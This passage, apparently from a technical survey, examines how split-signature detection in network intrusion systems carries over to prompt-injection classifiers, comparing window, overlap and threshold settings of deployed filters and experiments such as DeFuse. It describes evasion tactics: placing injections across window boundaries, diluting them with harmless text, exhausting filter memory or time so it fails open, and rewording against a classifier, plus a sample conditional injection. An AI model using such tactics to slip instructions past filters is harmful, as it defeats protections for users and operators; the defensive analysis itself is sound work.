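Varghese and colleagues wanted to avoid reassembling every connection just to catch the few that split a signature. Their system, Split-Detect, divides each signature into K equal pieces. A fast chip searches individual packets for any complete piece. If it finds one, it sends the connection to a slower processor, which reassembles the stream and checks for the full signature.

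For example, the 16-character signature "teapots and soup" can be split into four pieces of four characters: "teap", "ots ", "and " and "soup". To prevent any piece from appearing whole in a packet, the sender has to cut every piece. A packet between two of these cuts can contain at most the last three characters of one piece and the first three of the next, or six in total. For pieces of p characters, the limit is 2(p − 1). The sender could end the first packet with "tea", put "pot", "s an" and "d so" in the next three, and begin the last with "up". The first and last packets can be of normal size, but the three in the middle are conspicuously small.

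Small packets are also common in harmless traffic, so the chip doesn't divert a connection for just one. It counts small packets that come within a signature's length of each other, or that have out-of-order data between them, and diverts the connection when the count reaches K − 1. In the example, the third small packet triggers the diversion. The chip has already sent copies of the earlier small packets to the slow processor, so the processor can rebuild the middle of the signature.

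The paper proves that no complete signature gets through, but the proof has conditions:

- Receiving machines must refuse data that conflicts with data they have already received, which requires a small change to their software. Without this, large overlapping packets could deliver a signature a little at a time, and no small packets would appear.
- Signatures must be exact strings, or patterns with a fixed length.
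- The slow processor must treat the middle pieces alone as a match, because the first and last may have been in large packets that the chip didn't copy. In the example it would look for "ots and ", which also occurs in "carrots and onions".

Varghese and colleagues don't expect the third condition to cause more false alarms in practice, because harmless text would raise an alarm only if it also arrived in suspiciously small packets. They did not measure this, and they admit that it would be difficult to persuade security analysts to accept such partial matching.

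Short or common pieces would send too much innocent traffic to the slow processor, so the paper sets a minimum of four bytes and warns against pieces such as "HELO", which occurs at the start of ordinary email connections. The "and " in the example would be a bad choice for the same reason.

The reported savings come from simulations on recorded traffic. For 40-byte signatures in four pieces, the chip had to keep records for 6.8% of the connections in one recording and sent 10.9% of the packets to the slow processor. With eight pieces, the figures fell to 4.4% and 6.0%. Varghese and colleagues calculate that records for 5% of a million connections would take 7.5 megabits, which would fit on the chip.

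These figures are probably optimistic. The simulations included no signature pieces, so they leave out the traffic that the chip would divert because it found one. The share of connections also varied between networks. In a recording from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory it was 20.9%, which would take about 31 megabits of memory for a million connections. An attacker could raise the share by opening many connections and sending a small packet on each. Once the chip's memory is full, it has to divert every new connection that contains a small packet. Detection would continue only as long as the slow processor could handle the extra load.

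Antichi, Ficara and colleagues (2009) proposed another way to detect split signatures without reassembly, using counting Bloom filters, which are compact tables for checking whether an item belongs to a set.

Varghese and colleagues also considered overlap. If every packet began with the last X bytes of the previous one, any string of up to X bytes would appear whole in some packet. (By the rule L ≤ O + 1, this also holds for strings of X + 1 bytes.) They call this a "radical change" because it alters the protocol that all senders use. As a more practical alternative, they suggest copying the first and last X bytes of every packet to the slow processor. With X = 10 and an average packet of 200 bytes, this would add about 10% of the total traffic to that processor's load. Overlap is much easier for the operator of a text classifier, because the software already holds the text and can send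 any part of it to the classifier twice.

### What a text classifier can't carry over

An ordinary text classifier processes each window separately, like a keyword search that returns to state 0 at every cut, and keeps only a score from each one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the two parts of a split passage scored 0.30 and 0.20, while the whole passage scored 0.97. No formula can recover the 0.97 from the other two scores, because two unrelated harmless paragraphs could produce the same pair.

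Saving the classifier's internal values at the cut wouldn't solve the problem either. In a BERT-type model, each token's values depend on the tokens after it as well as those before it, so the values for the first part of the passage would have been different if the second part had been in the same window. A model that processes text strictly from left to right could save its values and continue, with the same result as in one uninterrupted pass. However, no equivalent of Aho and Corasick's proof exists for such a model. Its internal values come from training, and only testing can show how often they retain what is needed to recognise a harmful passage.

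Overlapping windows avoid the difficulty by carrying the text itself over from one window to the next. The guarantee is weaker than for signatures, because an exact search always finds an intact signature, while a classifier may give a passage a low score even when one window contains all of it.

Exact search can also detect signatures that consist of one string, then any amount of other data, then a second string. Varghese and colleagues suggest that the chip could send a copy of whichever string it finds first to the slow processor and divert the connection when the other appears. The distance between the strings doesn't matter, because the system only has to record that one of them has occurred. This method doesn't extend to content dispersed through ordinary language, which has no fixed strings to record.

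Split-Detect doesn't transfer directly to text classifiers, because it relies on the small packets that a sender has to create to split every piece of a signature. With text, the operator's software makes the cuts. A passage that falls across a window boundary looks no different from the same passage in the middle of a window, so the classifier has no sign of evasion to look for.

Using a fast check and then a slow one may still be useful. An operator could first score separate windows, then rescore the text around a cut whenever a window beside it exceeds a lower threshold, such as 0.15. This would catch the passage in the example, and it would take less computation than overlapping every window if few harmless windows exceeded the lower threshold. But this method would not guarantee detection, because a passage whose parts both score close to zero would still get through.

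Memory exhaustion is a smaller concern for text filters. A finished document has no missing packets, and a language model produces its answer in order, so the carry-over buffer stays small. A very long text can still use up the processing time because it takes many windows. The operator has to decide in advance what happens to a text that the classifier can't finish checking. If the software lets the text through, the filter fails open, and anyone who can submit a long enough text can bypass it.

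Ptacek and Newsham's main point applies directly to text. The classifier has to receive the same text as the downstream model, and correctly overlapping windows don't ensure this. Suppose a web page contains two parts of a harmful passage with 2,000 tokens of page code between them. If the software runs the classifier before removing the code, the two parts are adjacent only in the text the model receives. The software should therefore make all such changes before it runs the classifier.

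## What the documentation and code of deployed filters show

To apply the rule L ≤ O + 1 to a real product, an operator needs to know the window length, the overlap, the unit used for both, and how the software combines window scores. Makers publish some of this in manuals, changelogs and model cards (pages that describe a model and its uses). These records are good evidence of what the makers intended and how the software behaves by default. However, they do not include detection rates for passages that cross a chunk boundary, or the settings customers use. Most of the pages are undated, so the months given here are those in which each page had the content described.

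### One classifier in different software

Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which labels text as benign or malicious, processes up to 512 tokens at a time. In the model card (June 2026) and developer documentation (August 2026), Meta tells developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel, which the model card says is "to ensure violations are detected". Meta doesn't specify on either page whether the segments should overlap. Cutting the text every 512 tokens, as Liu did when testing Prompt Guard, follows the advice but can split any passage longer than one token. Overlapping the windows by half also follows the advice, and it keeps every passage of up to 257 tokens whole in at least one window.

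The code examples on the Prompt Guard model card don't split the input. They pass one short sentence to the classifier, so a developer who substitutes a long document has to add the splitting. Meta links to separate utilities that run Prompt Guard in parallel on long inputs. An operator should check the utilities' code before relying on them, to see whether they measure segments in tokens or characters and whether the segments overlap.

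Software that cut text every 512 characters would split a randomly placed 40-token passage about 36% of the time, compared with 7.6% for cuts every 512 tokens. The rate is higher because an English word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, and about 1.3 tokens, so 512 characters contain only about 110 tokens.

Software that splits text by token count can also miscount if it uses a standard tokeniser, because Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokeniser to resist tricks such as inserted spaces.

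DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* (June 2026) documents another set of utilities for Meta's classifier, in a library for high-performance computing. Two of the functions have very similar names. `get_jailbreak_score` scores one text, which should be no longer than 512 tokens. `get_jailbreak_scores_for_texts` accepts texts of any length, splits them into chunks, runs up to 16 chunks at a time by default and applies the maximum rule. A developer who calls the first function on a long document gets no chunking. DragonHPC does not state the chunk size or whether the chunks overlap.

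Groq runs models for customers over the internet. Its *Prompt Guard 2 86M* (June 2026) gives a limit of 512 tokens and advises customers to split longer inputs themselves and scan the segments in parallel, again without mentioning overlap. The price is $0.04 per million input tokens. Scanning a million documents of 10,000 tokens each would cost $400 with non-overlapping windows and about $790 with windows that overlap by half, excluding the charge for the classifier's short outputs. At that price, delay and false alarms are probably stronger reasons than money for keeping the overlap small.

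Judging by Meta's timings, using a smaller model is another way to offset the extra processing time of overlapping windows. On an A100 graphics processor, the standard version of Prompt Guard 2 takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens, while a smaller version takes 19.3. If the processor handles one window at a time, the standard version takes about 1.8 seconds to classify a 10,000-token text in 20 separate windows, while the smaller version takes under 0.8 seconds to classify it in 39 overlapping ones.

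The smaller version is also less accurate, with a TPR of 88.7% at 1% FPR on Meta's private benchmark, against 97.5% for the standard version. That 8.8-point loss is slightly larger than the 7.6% of randomly placed 40-token passages that separate windows would cut. Accepting the loss to avoid those cuts therefore makes sense only if the harmful passages are longer, or if someone deliberately places them where they would be cut.

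The AI Gateway from F5, a network security company, handles traffic between a company's applications and the language models they use, and filters called processors inspect the text. F5's *Prompt Guard* (December 2025) specifies a default window of 512 tokens for one processor, with a default overlap of half the window. The processor is "Built with Llama" and supports the same eight languages as Meta's standard version, so it probably runs Meta's classifier, although F5 does not identify the model. F5 labels the processor experimental and warns customers not to use it in production.

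### F5's sliding window

The gateway's main filter for injections has a much shorter window. F5's *Prompt Injection* (December 2025) gives a default of 128 tokens, and the operator can choose any size from 32 to 512. The overlap is again half the window by default. F5 explains that if an attack lies on the boundary between two chunks, "an overlapping interim chunk will contain it".

At least one window always contains the whole attack if the attack is no longer than 65 tokens, or about 50 English words. If a 100-token attack starts at a random position, there is a 55% chance that no window contains all of it. One window always contains at least 82 of the 100 tokens, so the classifier may still recognise the attack. An attack longer than 128 tokens never fits in a window at the default setting.

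With an overlap of half a window, the classifier reads almost every token twice, whatever the window length. The longest passage that always fits, however, grows with the window:

| Window | Overlap | Longest passage that always fits | Windows for a 10,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 16 tokens | 17 tokens | 624 |
| 128 tokens | 64 tokens | 65 tokens | 156 |
| 512 tokens | 256 tokens | 257 tokens | 39 |

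Raising the window from 128 tokens to 512 protects passages about four times as long without increasing the number of tokens read. The drawbacks are that attention takes more computation and a short attack is surrounded by more harmless text. F5 does not explain why it chose 128.

An operator can turn the overlap off by setting it to 0, or raise it to one token less than the window. With a 128-token window, the highest setting splits a 10,000-token text into 9,873 windows, compared with 156 at the default. A fixed overlap can become outdated because it does not change with the window. If an operator sets it to 64 and later raises the window to 512, the overlap and the protection it provides stay the same, whereas the default overlap would have risen to 256.

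The processor runs 16 windows at a time by default, so a 10,000-token text takes ten batches with overlap (156 windows) and five without (79 windows). F5 advises customers to test window and batch sizes on their own hardware with representative data. It mostly discusses memory and speed, but an operator could use the same tests to check whether the filter still detects known attacks when they are moved across window boundaries.

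The threshold affects whether a filter still catches an attack that is split between chunks. F5's default is 0.5, but its sample configuration uses 0.95. As an invented example, suppose a whole attack scores 0.97 and the largest piece of a split attack scores 0.80. The processor would flag both at a threshold of 0.5, but only the whole attack at 0.95. A customer who copies the sample configuration to reduce false alarms may therefore also miss attacks that the overlap is too short to keep whole.

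F5 does not state how it combines the window scores. The sample output of its Prompt Guard processor contains one score, 0.64, for the label "malicious". That is consistent with the maximum rule, but averaging would also produce a single score.

Other settings can leave text unprotected regardless of the overlap. By default, both injection processors skip system messages (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and assistant messages (the model's earlier answers). The Prompt Injection processor also works only in English, so F5 tells customers to run a language filter first to reject text in other languages. Unless the customer sets the processor to reject attacks, it only tags the request.

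A third processor, F5's *Content Guard* (January 2026), looks for harmful subjects, such as weapons or self-harm, in both prompts and answers. It is also experimental, and measures its window in characters, with a default of 4,096 and a range of 32 to 512,000. F5 describes the default overlap as half the chunk size "in tokens", but 2,048 tokens would be longer than the default window, which holds only about 890 tokens of English. F5 almost certainly means 2,048 characters, in which case any passage of up to 2,049 characters, or about 340 English words, appears whole in at least one window.

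All these settings may be out of date. On January 14, 2026, F5 (2026) announced the general availability of AI Guardrails, a separate product for inspecting AI traffic. By August, F5 had significantly changed the gateway and moved it into a larger security platform. The trade publication SecurityBrief US reports that the gateway now relies on AI Guardrails for inspection. Customers of the new version will need to check its window and overlap.

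### LLM Guard and the long prompt

LLM Guard is an open-source library from the security company Protect AI, with separate scanners for injections, personal data and other risks. Protect AI's *Changelog* records several changes to how the library handles long text. In November 2023, version 0.3.1 began truncating long prompts to the model's maximum length. Protect AI listed this as a fix, probably because longer prompts had caused errors, but it left any text past that limit unscanned.

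By June 2024, gabrieleai, a user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had reported in *Long text is systematically not detected* that a classifier missed an injection at the end of almost any encyclopedia article. The classifier's developers replied that one reason was the limited input length of BERT-type models. They planned to try longer windows, but thought it better to change how the software truncates the text.

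The user's example doesn't fit that explanation well. It has about 270 words, or roughly 350 tokens, so a 512-token window would probably have contained all of it, including the injection. Dilution is a more likely cause, since the injection was only a small part of the text. If so, a shorter window might have helped, but a different truncation or a 512-token sliding window would not have.

Protect AI also added settings, which it calls "match types", for scanning a prompt in parts. Version 0.3.7, from early 2024, introduced sentence matching to improve accuracy, with a warning that it would be slower. Version 0.3.12 added more match types in April 2024. The sample code in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* (November 2025) still uses the full-text setting, although a note beside it suggests that another match type may improve accuracy on longer prompts. A developer who copies the sample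 unchanged may therefore have long prompts truncated.

If sentence matching scores each sentence alone, as its name implies, it leaves no text unread but splits every injection longer than one sentence. The setting therefore suits injections that a classifier can recognise from a single sentence.

Chunking also caused trouble for scanners that edit text. In October 2023, Protect AI removed it from two scanners for personal and sensitive data because it was "breaking redaction", the step that blanks out such data. The changelog gives no further detail, but chunking does make redaction harder. A filter that only blocks text needs one score, while a filter that redacts has to find the exact position of each name in the full document. If a name falls in the overlap between two windows, the software also has to treat the two detections as one.

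Protect AI's published speed tests do not cover long prompts. They used an input length of 384, which fits in one 512-token window whether it means characters or tokens. With an optimised version of the model, the scanner took an average of 7.65 milliseconds on an Amazon machine with a graphics processor and 104 milliseconds on a machine without one. At those speeds, running 39 windows one after another would take about 0.3 seconds on the first machine and 4 seconds on the second, and somewhat longer in practice because full windows are longer than the test input. Doubling the number of windows could therefore add a noticeable delay on a machine without a graphics processor.

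Protect AI no longer maintains the library or its models, according to AppSec Santa's *LLM Guard*, and the last release was in May 2025. Ben writes in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on the website of the software company Grepture, that the code became read-only on July 9, 2026. Developers can still install the library, so companies may keep using its defaults for years.

### The settings compared

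In the table, "not stated" means the maker's page gives no value. No maker states that its windows do not overlap, although F5 lets customers turn the overlap off.

| Product and date | Window | Overlap | How it combines scores | Input over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama Prompt Guard 2 (June 2026) | 512 tokens | Not stated | Not stated | The developer splits it |
| Groq, hosted Prompt Guard 2 (June 2026) | 512 tokens | Not stated | Not stated | The customer splits it |
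| DragonHPC, Prompt Guard utilities (June 2026) | At most 512 tokens recommended; chunk size not stated | Not stated | Maximum rule | One function splits it |
| F5, Prompt Injection (December 2025) | 128 tokens by default | 64 tokens | Not stated | The processor splits it |
| F5, Prompt Guard (December 2025) | 512 tokens by default | 256 tokens | Not stated | The processor splits it |
| F5, Content Guard (January 2026) | 4,096 characters by default | 2,048 characters | Not stated | The processor splits it |
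| Protect AI, LLM Guard (November 2023 to May 2025) | The model's maximum | Not stated | Not stated | Truncation from version 0.3.1; other match types later |

A limit on request size can create a second set of cuts. Pangea's *AI Guard* (March 2026), an online service that scans text for malicious content and personal data, accepts up to 10 KB at a time, or about 1,700 English words. Thai characters usually take three bytes each, so the limit allows only about a third as many Thai characters. A customer who divides a longer text between requests has to overlap those pieces too, because the service can't rejoin a passage split between requests, however well it handles each one.

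F5's default overlap of half a window is simple, but other settings can give the same protection with less computation. Sheltron, with its 1,024-token window, protects the same 257-token passages as F5's Prompt Guard processor but processes each token 1.33 times on average instead of twice. F5's customers can't use this setting because neither injection processor allows a window longer than 512 tokens. But a customer who needs to protect passages of only 129 tokens could keep the 512-token window and reduce the overlap to 128, which would cut the number of windows for a 10,000-token text from 39 to 26.

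## Experiments on window size, stride and false alarms

F5's manuals give a window length and an overlap but no detection rates. Szczepaniak and colleagues published all three for DeFuse, their detector, which uses 15-word windows and a stride of 5 words. DeFuse ranked harmful documents above harmless ones almost perfectly at every position and length they tried. But with the threshold fixed at 0.5, it also flagged every harmless 2,000-word document.

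### How DeFuse works

DeFuse looks for conditional injections, which are instructions for an assistant to act only after some event. In the soup example, the planted comment might contain an instruction to write a poem about teapots once the user says "thanks". The assistant would answer the first request normally and write the poem a turn later.

FastText turns the words in each window into a list of 384 numbers. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, then scores the window by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results. Under the maximum rule, the document's score is its highest window score. The researchers compared 20 combinations of text encoder and classifier, all with the same windows. The best had an AUC of 0.9997. No combination without FastText exceeded 0.9966, although some used much larger encoders.

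The training set had 7,844 texts, half of them real emails from the energy company Enron and half synthetic injections. Software assembled the injections from 32 sentence patterns, 10 condition words such as "if" and "when", 24 triggers and 104 commands, which allow almost 800,000 combinations.

DeFuse's harmful training examples were bare injections, while its harmless ones were whole emails. It may therefore have learned to treat short texts as suspicious, which would cause false alarms when it scores 15-word windows. Szczepaniak and colleagues found this shortcut in an early version of another benchmark, where the injections had about 20 words and the harmless texts about 120. They fixed that benchmark by placing the injections inside longer documents, but they trained DeFuse without this change, and nobody has measured how much that matters.

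### Position and length

For the position test, the researchers cut 100-word segments from an archive of Hillary Clinton's emails and inserted an injection at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They tested each position with 500 injected segments and the same 500 harmless ones. DeFuse's AUC was 0.9998 or 0.9999 at every position. With the threshold set high enough that it flagged no harmless segments, DeFuse still caught between 98.6% and 99.2% of the injections, so it detected those at either end of the text about as well as those in the middle.

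The length test used 500 harmless and 500 injected documents at each of seven lengths, with the injection placed in the middle. Szczepaniak and colleagues timed DeFuse separately at five of these lengths, on a laptop without a graphics processor.

| Words | Windows in a harmless document | AUC | TPR with no false alarms | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.0000 | 99.8% | 6.4% | 0.43 ms |
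| 50 | 8 | 1.0000 | 99.2% | 17.0% | not measured |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 99.2% | 30.6% | 0.90 ms |
| 250 | 48 | 0.9997 | 98.2% | 58.4% | not measured |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 96.2% | 85.6% | 2.89 ms |
| 1,000 | 198 | 0.9986 | 95.4% | 98.4% | 5.38 ms |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.9978 | 96.8% | 100% | 9.83 ms |

The AUC hardly changes, because harmless and injected documents both score higher as they get longer, and the injected ones still score above the harmless ones. But with a fixed threshold, the rising scores mean that more harmless documents are flagged. At 2,000 words, DeFuse with a threshold of 0.5 is useless as a filter, even though a higher threshold would catch 96.8% of the injections without flagging any of the 500 harmless documents.

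A high TPR on long documents can also be misleading. If harmless text makes DeFuse flag every 2,000-word document, it will flag those with an injection even if the windows containing the injection score zero. AUC avoids this problem because the harmless documents have almost as many chances to score high by accident.

The last few injections are much harder to catch in long documents. To catch all 500 injections, DeFuse would have to flag 0.2% of harmless documents that are 20 words long and 29.6% of those that are 2,000 words long. Each figure is noisy because it depends entirely on the lowest-scoring injected document. The rate was 13.0% at 250 words but 5.6% at 500 words, and the researchers could not explain the dip.

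Time was not a problem, despite the large overlap. Even at 2,000 words, 99% of the runs finished within about 18 milliseconds.

### How false alarms compound

Suppose each harmless window has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, and the windows are independent of each other. A document with N windows avoids a false alarm only if every window does, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The false-positive rate for the whole document is therefore

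1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of at least one. Szczepaniak and colleagues use 402 because their 2,000-word documents have that many windows when they contain an injection. The harmless versions have 398, which also gives 98%.

The measurements test the assumption of independence. A harmless 20-word document has two windows and an FPR of 6.4%, so p would be 3.25% if the windows were independent. The formula then predicts an FPR of 45% at 100 words and 96% at 500, but the measured rates were 31% and 86%. The windows are evidently not independent, at least when there are only a few of them.

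Overlap is probably the main reason. Neighbouring windows share 10 of their 15 words, so a harmless phrase that triggers the classifier in one window often triggers it in the next, but the document still counts as only one false alarm. A slightly different calculation that allows for this gives the first window a 4.5% chance of a false alarm and each later window a 2% chance if no earlier window has caused one.

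| Words | Measured FPR | Predicted with independent windows | Predicted with 4.5%, then 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 50 | 17.0% | 23.2% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 30.6% | 44.9% | 32.3% |
| 250 | 58.4% | 79.6% | 63.0% |
| 500 | 85.6% | 96.1% | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

The second set of predictions is much closer, but the two rates come from fitting these same measurements, so the match isn't independent evidence.

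If the 4.5% figure is roughly right, overlap causes only a small part of the false alarms, because the classifier has to classify all the text even without it. A 100-word document would have seven windows without overlap instead of 18, and a 4.5% chance of a false alarm in each would give an FPR of about 28%, compared with the measured 31%. At 500 words, the FPR would fall from 86% to about 79%. The no-overlap figures are estimates, since Szczepaniak and colleagues never changed the stride.

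The researchers cut their test documents from a pool of emails, so a 2,000-word document probably contains several emails on different subjects. A real document, such as a long report by one author, may instead use the same triggering phrase many times or not at all. This would concentrate false alarms in fewer documents, and the FPR would rise more slowly with length.

### Thresholds that depend on length

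An operator who wants a document-level FPR of α can solve the formula for the rate allowed in each window:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

To keep the FPR at 5% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, the false alarm rate per window can be at most about 0.013%, or one in roughly 7,800 harmless windows. For a 200-word email with 38 windows, the limit is 0.135%. A threshold set for the email therefore allows a per-window false alarm rate about ten times too high for the longer document.

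Szczepaniak and colleagues showed the effect of ignoring this when they set the threshold at 0.9379, aiming for a false positive rate of 5% on Enron emails, and applied it to five other document collections at their natural lengths.

| Collection | Median length | Windows at that length | AUC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 200 words | 38 | 0.9997 | 5.8% |
| Clinton emails | 200 words | 38 | 0.9997 | 9.3% |
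| C4 (web pages) | 212 words | 40 | 0.9985 | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia articles | 979 words | 193 | 0.9942 | 46.0% |
| GovReport (US government reports) | 6,690 words | 1,335 | 0.9939 | 83.9% |

Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of windows rather than the subject matter. Length is clearly the larger factor, because the FPR was at most 8.5% in all five collections when every document was cropped to 100 words and the threshold was set for that length. Subject matter still plays some part, since the FPR for the cropped documents was 8.5% for Wikipedia and 3.6% for Enron. The median web page also has almost the same number of windows as the median Enron email, but three times as many web pages caused false alarms. Some of that difference may come from a minority of very long pages, which the median does not reflect.

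Scoring a sample of harmless documents of each length and setting the threshold from their scores is safer than using the formula. For an FPR of 5%, 25 of 500 sample documents should score above the threshold. This method doesn't assume that scores within a document are independent, and the sample can come from the operator's own traffic. When those scores tend to rise and fall together, the formula gives a higher threshold than necessary, which causes fewer false alarms but more missed injections.

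Someone who plants an injection can make the threshold stricter by adding harmless text. In the length test, the true positive rate with no false alarms fell by only three percentage points as the text grew from 20 to 2,000 words. The drop could be much larger for a classifier that is worse at separating injections from harmless text.

A stricter threshold also works only if scores still differ near the top of the scale. On text that tools returned to an agent, a retrained version of DeFuse gave 4.5% of harmless items a score of at least 0.9999. The researchers could not reach their target FPR of 1% because so many items had nearly identical scores. The nearest usable threshold gave an FPR of 0.10%, and 25.8% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 34.3% without a defence. With an FPR of 5%, only 3.0% succeeded. An operator may be able to separate some of the ties by using the classifier's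 raw output, before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1.

### Catching a passage that never fits in one window

The injected documents in the length test have four more windows than the harmless ones. At a stride of 5 words, the injections were therefore about 20 words long, which agrees with the median length that Szczepaniak and colleagues report for the related benchmark. Injections of that length can't fit in a 15-word window, yet DeFuse caught nearly all of them.

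DeFuse therefore doesn't need the whole passage. The researchers think conditional wording is distinctive enough for a classifier to recognise within 15 words. FastText probably helps too, because it averages over the words in a window, and a few missing words change the average only slightly.

The rule L ≤ O + 1 shows when a passage always fits whole in a window. A similar rule applies to passages longer than the window. At least one window lies entirely inside the passage, wherever the passage starts, if and only if

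L ≥ W + S − 1.

In the worst case, the passage starts one word after a window does. The next window then starts S − 1 words into the passage, so the passage must be at least W + S − 1 words long to fill it. For DeFuse this minimum is 19 words, so a 20-word injection always fills at least one window, with no harmless text to dilute it.

The position and length tests varied how deep the injection was in the document but not how it lined up with the windows. The five insertion points in the position test were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 words into the segment, all multiples of the 5-word stride, so every injection began exactly where a window began. The midpoints in the length test are also multiples of 5. With such a short stride, other alignments would probably make little difference, and checking them would take only five versions of each document.

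The result is encouraging for passages that a classifier can recognise from a part. With 512-token windows and a stride of 256, for example, a passage of 258 tokens or more may not fit whole in any window, but a classifier may still recognise it from the part in one window. The result is less encouraging for passages whose parts look harmless on their own, such as the two halves of the soup comment. An operator can test which case applies by scoring pieces of known harmful passages separately. If a 30-token piece is always enough for the classifier to recognise the passage, the overlap only has to keep that piece whole.

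### Shorter and longer windows

Szczepaniak and colleagues chose short windows to limit dilution, and a study of legal contracts shows how severe dilution can be. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven open classifiers on instructions planted in contracts to influence an AI reviewer. They scored each instruction alone and then inside 60 contracts. For nine of the classifiers, they cut the contracts into separate 512-token windows.

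The first version of Protect AI's classifier flagged three of the four instructions written in the style of a chat prompt when they stood alone, but it flagged those three only 2% of the time inside contracts that it had otherwise passed. PIGuard flagged all four when they stood alone and flagged them 54% of the time inside the contracts.

But a long window doesn't always have this effect. A classifier from Horizon Labs, with a window of 2,048 tokens, flagged all four instructions when they appeared alone and 99% of the time when they appeared in contracts. Horizon Labs had trained it specifically on injections inside documents, which probably mattered more than the length of the window. It also flagged 38% of the contracts after the researchers inserted harmless text, so part of its success may come from detecting out-of-place text.

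Shortening the window can also change how often each window triggers a false alarm. Heimann and colleagues scored passages of different lengths, the shortest being two tokens, from 300 places in the middle of contracts. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged short passages far more often than long ones, and its flag rate fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. Cutting its window from 512 tokens to 64 would give a document eight times as many windows and make each one more likely to cause a false alarm. Two other classifiers flagged almost everything once the text reached 16 to 24 tokens, while most flagged almost nothing at any length.

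This is a practical reason to avoid a short window at the end of a text. Heimann and colleagues did so by dividing the remaining text evenly between the last two windows whenever the final one would have been less than half full.

The differences between classifiers also show that using many windows doesn't always cause many false alarms. On 510 public contracts, two classifiers flagged every document, while the standard version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged one. All three read each contract in separate 512-token windows and flagged it if any window scored above 0.5. If the false-alarm rate per window is low enough, even a long document rarely causes a false alarm. A low false-positive rate is of little value on its own, though. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 510 contracts, but it was no better than chance at ranking contracts with planted instructions above clean ones.

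Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem with thresholds. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested how thresholds set on long texts perform on short ones. For Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, a threshold set for an FPR of 5% produced an FPR of 29.4% on texts of ten tokens. Another detector's score moved in the opposite direction, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more AI text. An operator who changes the window length therefore has to set the threshold again, and can't assume whether it should go up or down.

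### A stride test on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues varied the stride in a test of detectors for AI-written Chinese. They had a GPT model rewrite each of 973 human-written news articles. Six detectors then scored both versions in 512-token windows, with overlaps from 0% to 95% in steps of five percentage points. Each document's score was the average over its windows rather than the maximum.

Adjacent strides gave similar AUCs. The mean AUC was highest at a stride of 256 tokens (an overlap of half a window) for three detectors that need no training on labelled examples, and at 410 tokens (an overlap of about 20%) for three trained detectors. Yang and colleagues used these two strides for the rest of their benchmark.

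These results are a reasonable guide for detecting AI-written articles, but they can't show how much overlap a content filter needs. The model had rewritten the whole article, so every window contained evidence of AI writing, and the evidence wasn't confined to a short passage that a window boundary could split. The articles averaged only about 1,300 Chinese characters. If each character takes about one token, an average article needs three windows without overlap and five at a stride of 256. Averaging across windows also prevents one unusual window from deciding the result.

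A test with short harmful passages would be closer to the task, but placing them at random would still hide most of the problem. If 500 documents each contained a 40-token passage at a random position, and the classifier used non-overlapping 512-token windows, about 38 of the passages would cross a window boundary. If the classifier still recognised half of those, the boundaries would lower the TPR by less than four percentage points, which the operator might attribute to ordinary errors. An attacker who placed every passage across a boundary would get half of them past the classifier.

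Choosing the cut position carefully could reduce detection even further. Some cuts leave a recognisable command in one window, while others split it so that neither part looks suspicious. An attacker who can test the classifier would keep only the cuts that evade it, so the average detection rate over all cuts is also too optimistic.

A better test uses the same document and passage throughout and moves the passage across a window boundary one token at a time. The operator can then report the TPR at the worst position, at a fixed FPR, alongside the average. Without overlap, a 40-token passage has only 39 positions that cross a given cut, so the test takes little compute. Running it with and without overlap would show how many misses the overlap prevents. Neither Szczepaniak and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran this comparison.

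### New wording and adaptive attackers

DeFuse was less accurate on injections built from parts absent from its training data. In ten trials, Szczepaniak and colleagues trained it on 70% of the patterns, condition words, triggers and other components, then tested it on injections made only from the remaining 30% and placed in the middle of 100-word documents. With more natural phrasing, DeFuse caught 88.0% of the injections at an FPR of 4.7%, with an AUC of 0.977. In the earlier test on 100-word documents, which used injections from the full set of components, it caught all of them at similar false-positive rates.

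Even this harder test used injections that software had assembled without feedback from DeFuse. The researchers did not test an adaptive attacker, who would reword the condition until DeFuse no longer recognised it. They call this the most important gap in their work. DeFuse relies on the wording of a conditional instruction, so a reworded injection might evade detection even when every window is in the right place.

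## Experiments on what classifiers recognise, and how window scores are combined

Many classifiers miss even well-known injections that lie wholly inside a window, and how many they miss depends heavily on the kind of text around the injection. Liu tested fifteen classifiers on three collections and found that the best classifier on one could be among the worst on another.

### One classifier, three collections

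Two of the collections simulate agents at work. AgentDojo covers tasks such as email and banking, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task, without a language model, and recorded what the tools returned. Liu then planted injections in the simulated data, repeated the calls and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Liu compared outputs because AgentDojo changes the line breaks in long text, so searching for the planted text missed every copy of one common attack. The third collection, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

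The table gives the share of injections that five of the classifiers caught at an FPR of 1%.

| Classifier | What it read of a long input | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M, the standard version) | All of it, in separate 512-token windows | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | The first 512 tokens | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | All of it, in overlapping 1,024-token windows | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
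| Prismor | The beginning, up to 512 tokens with its template | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
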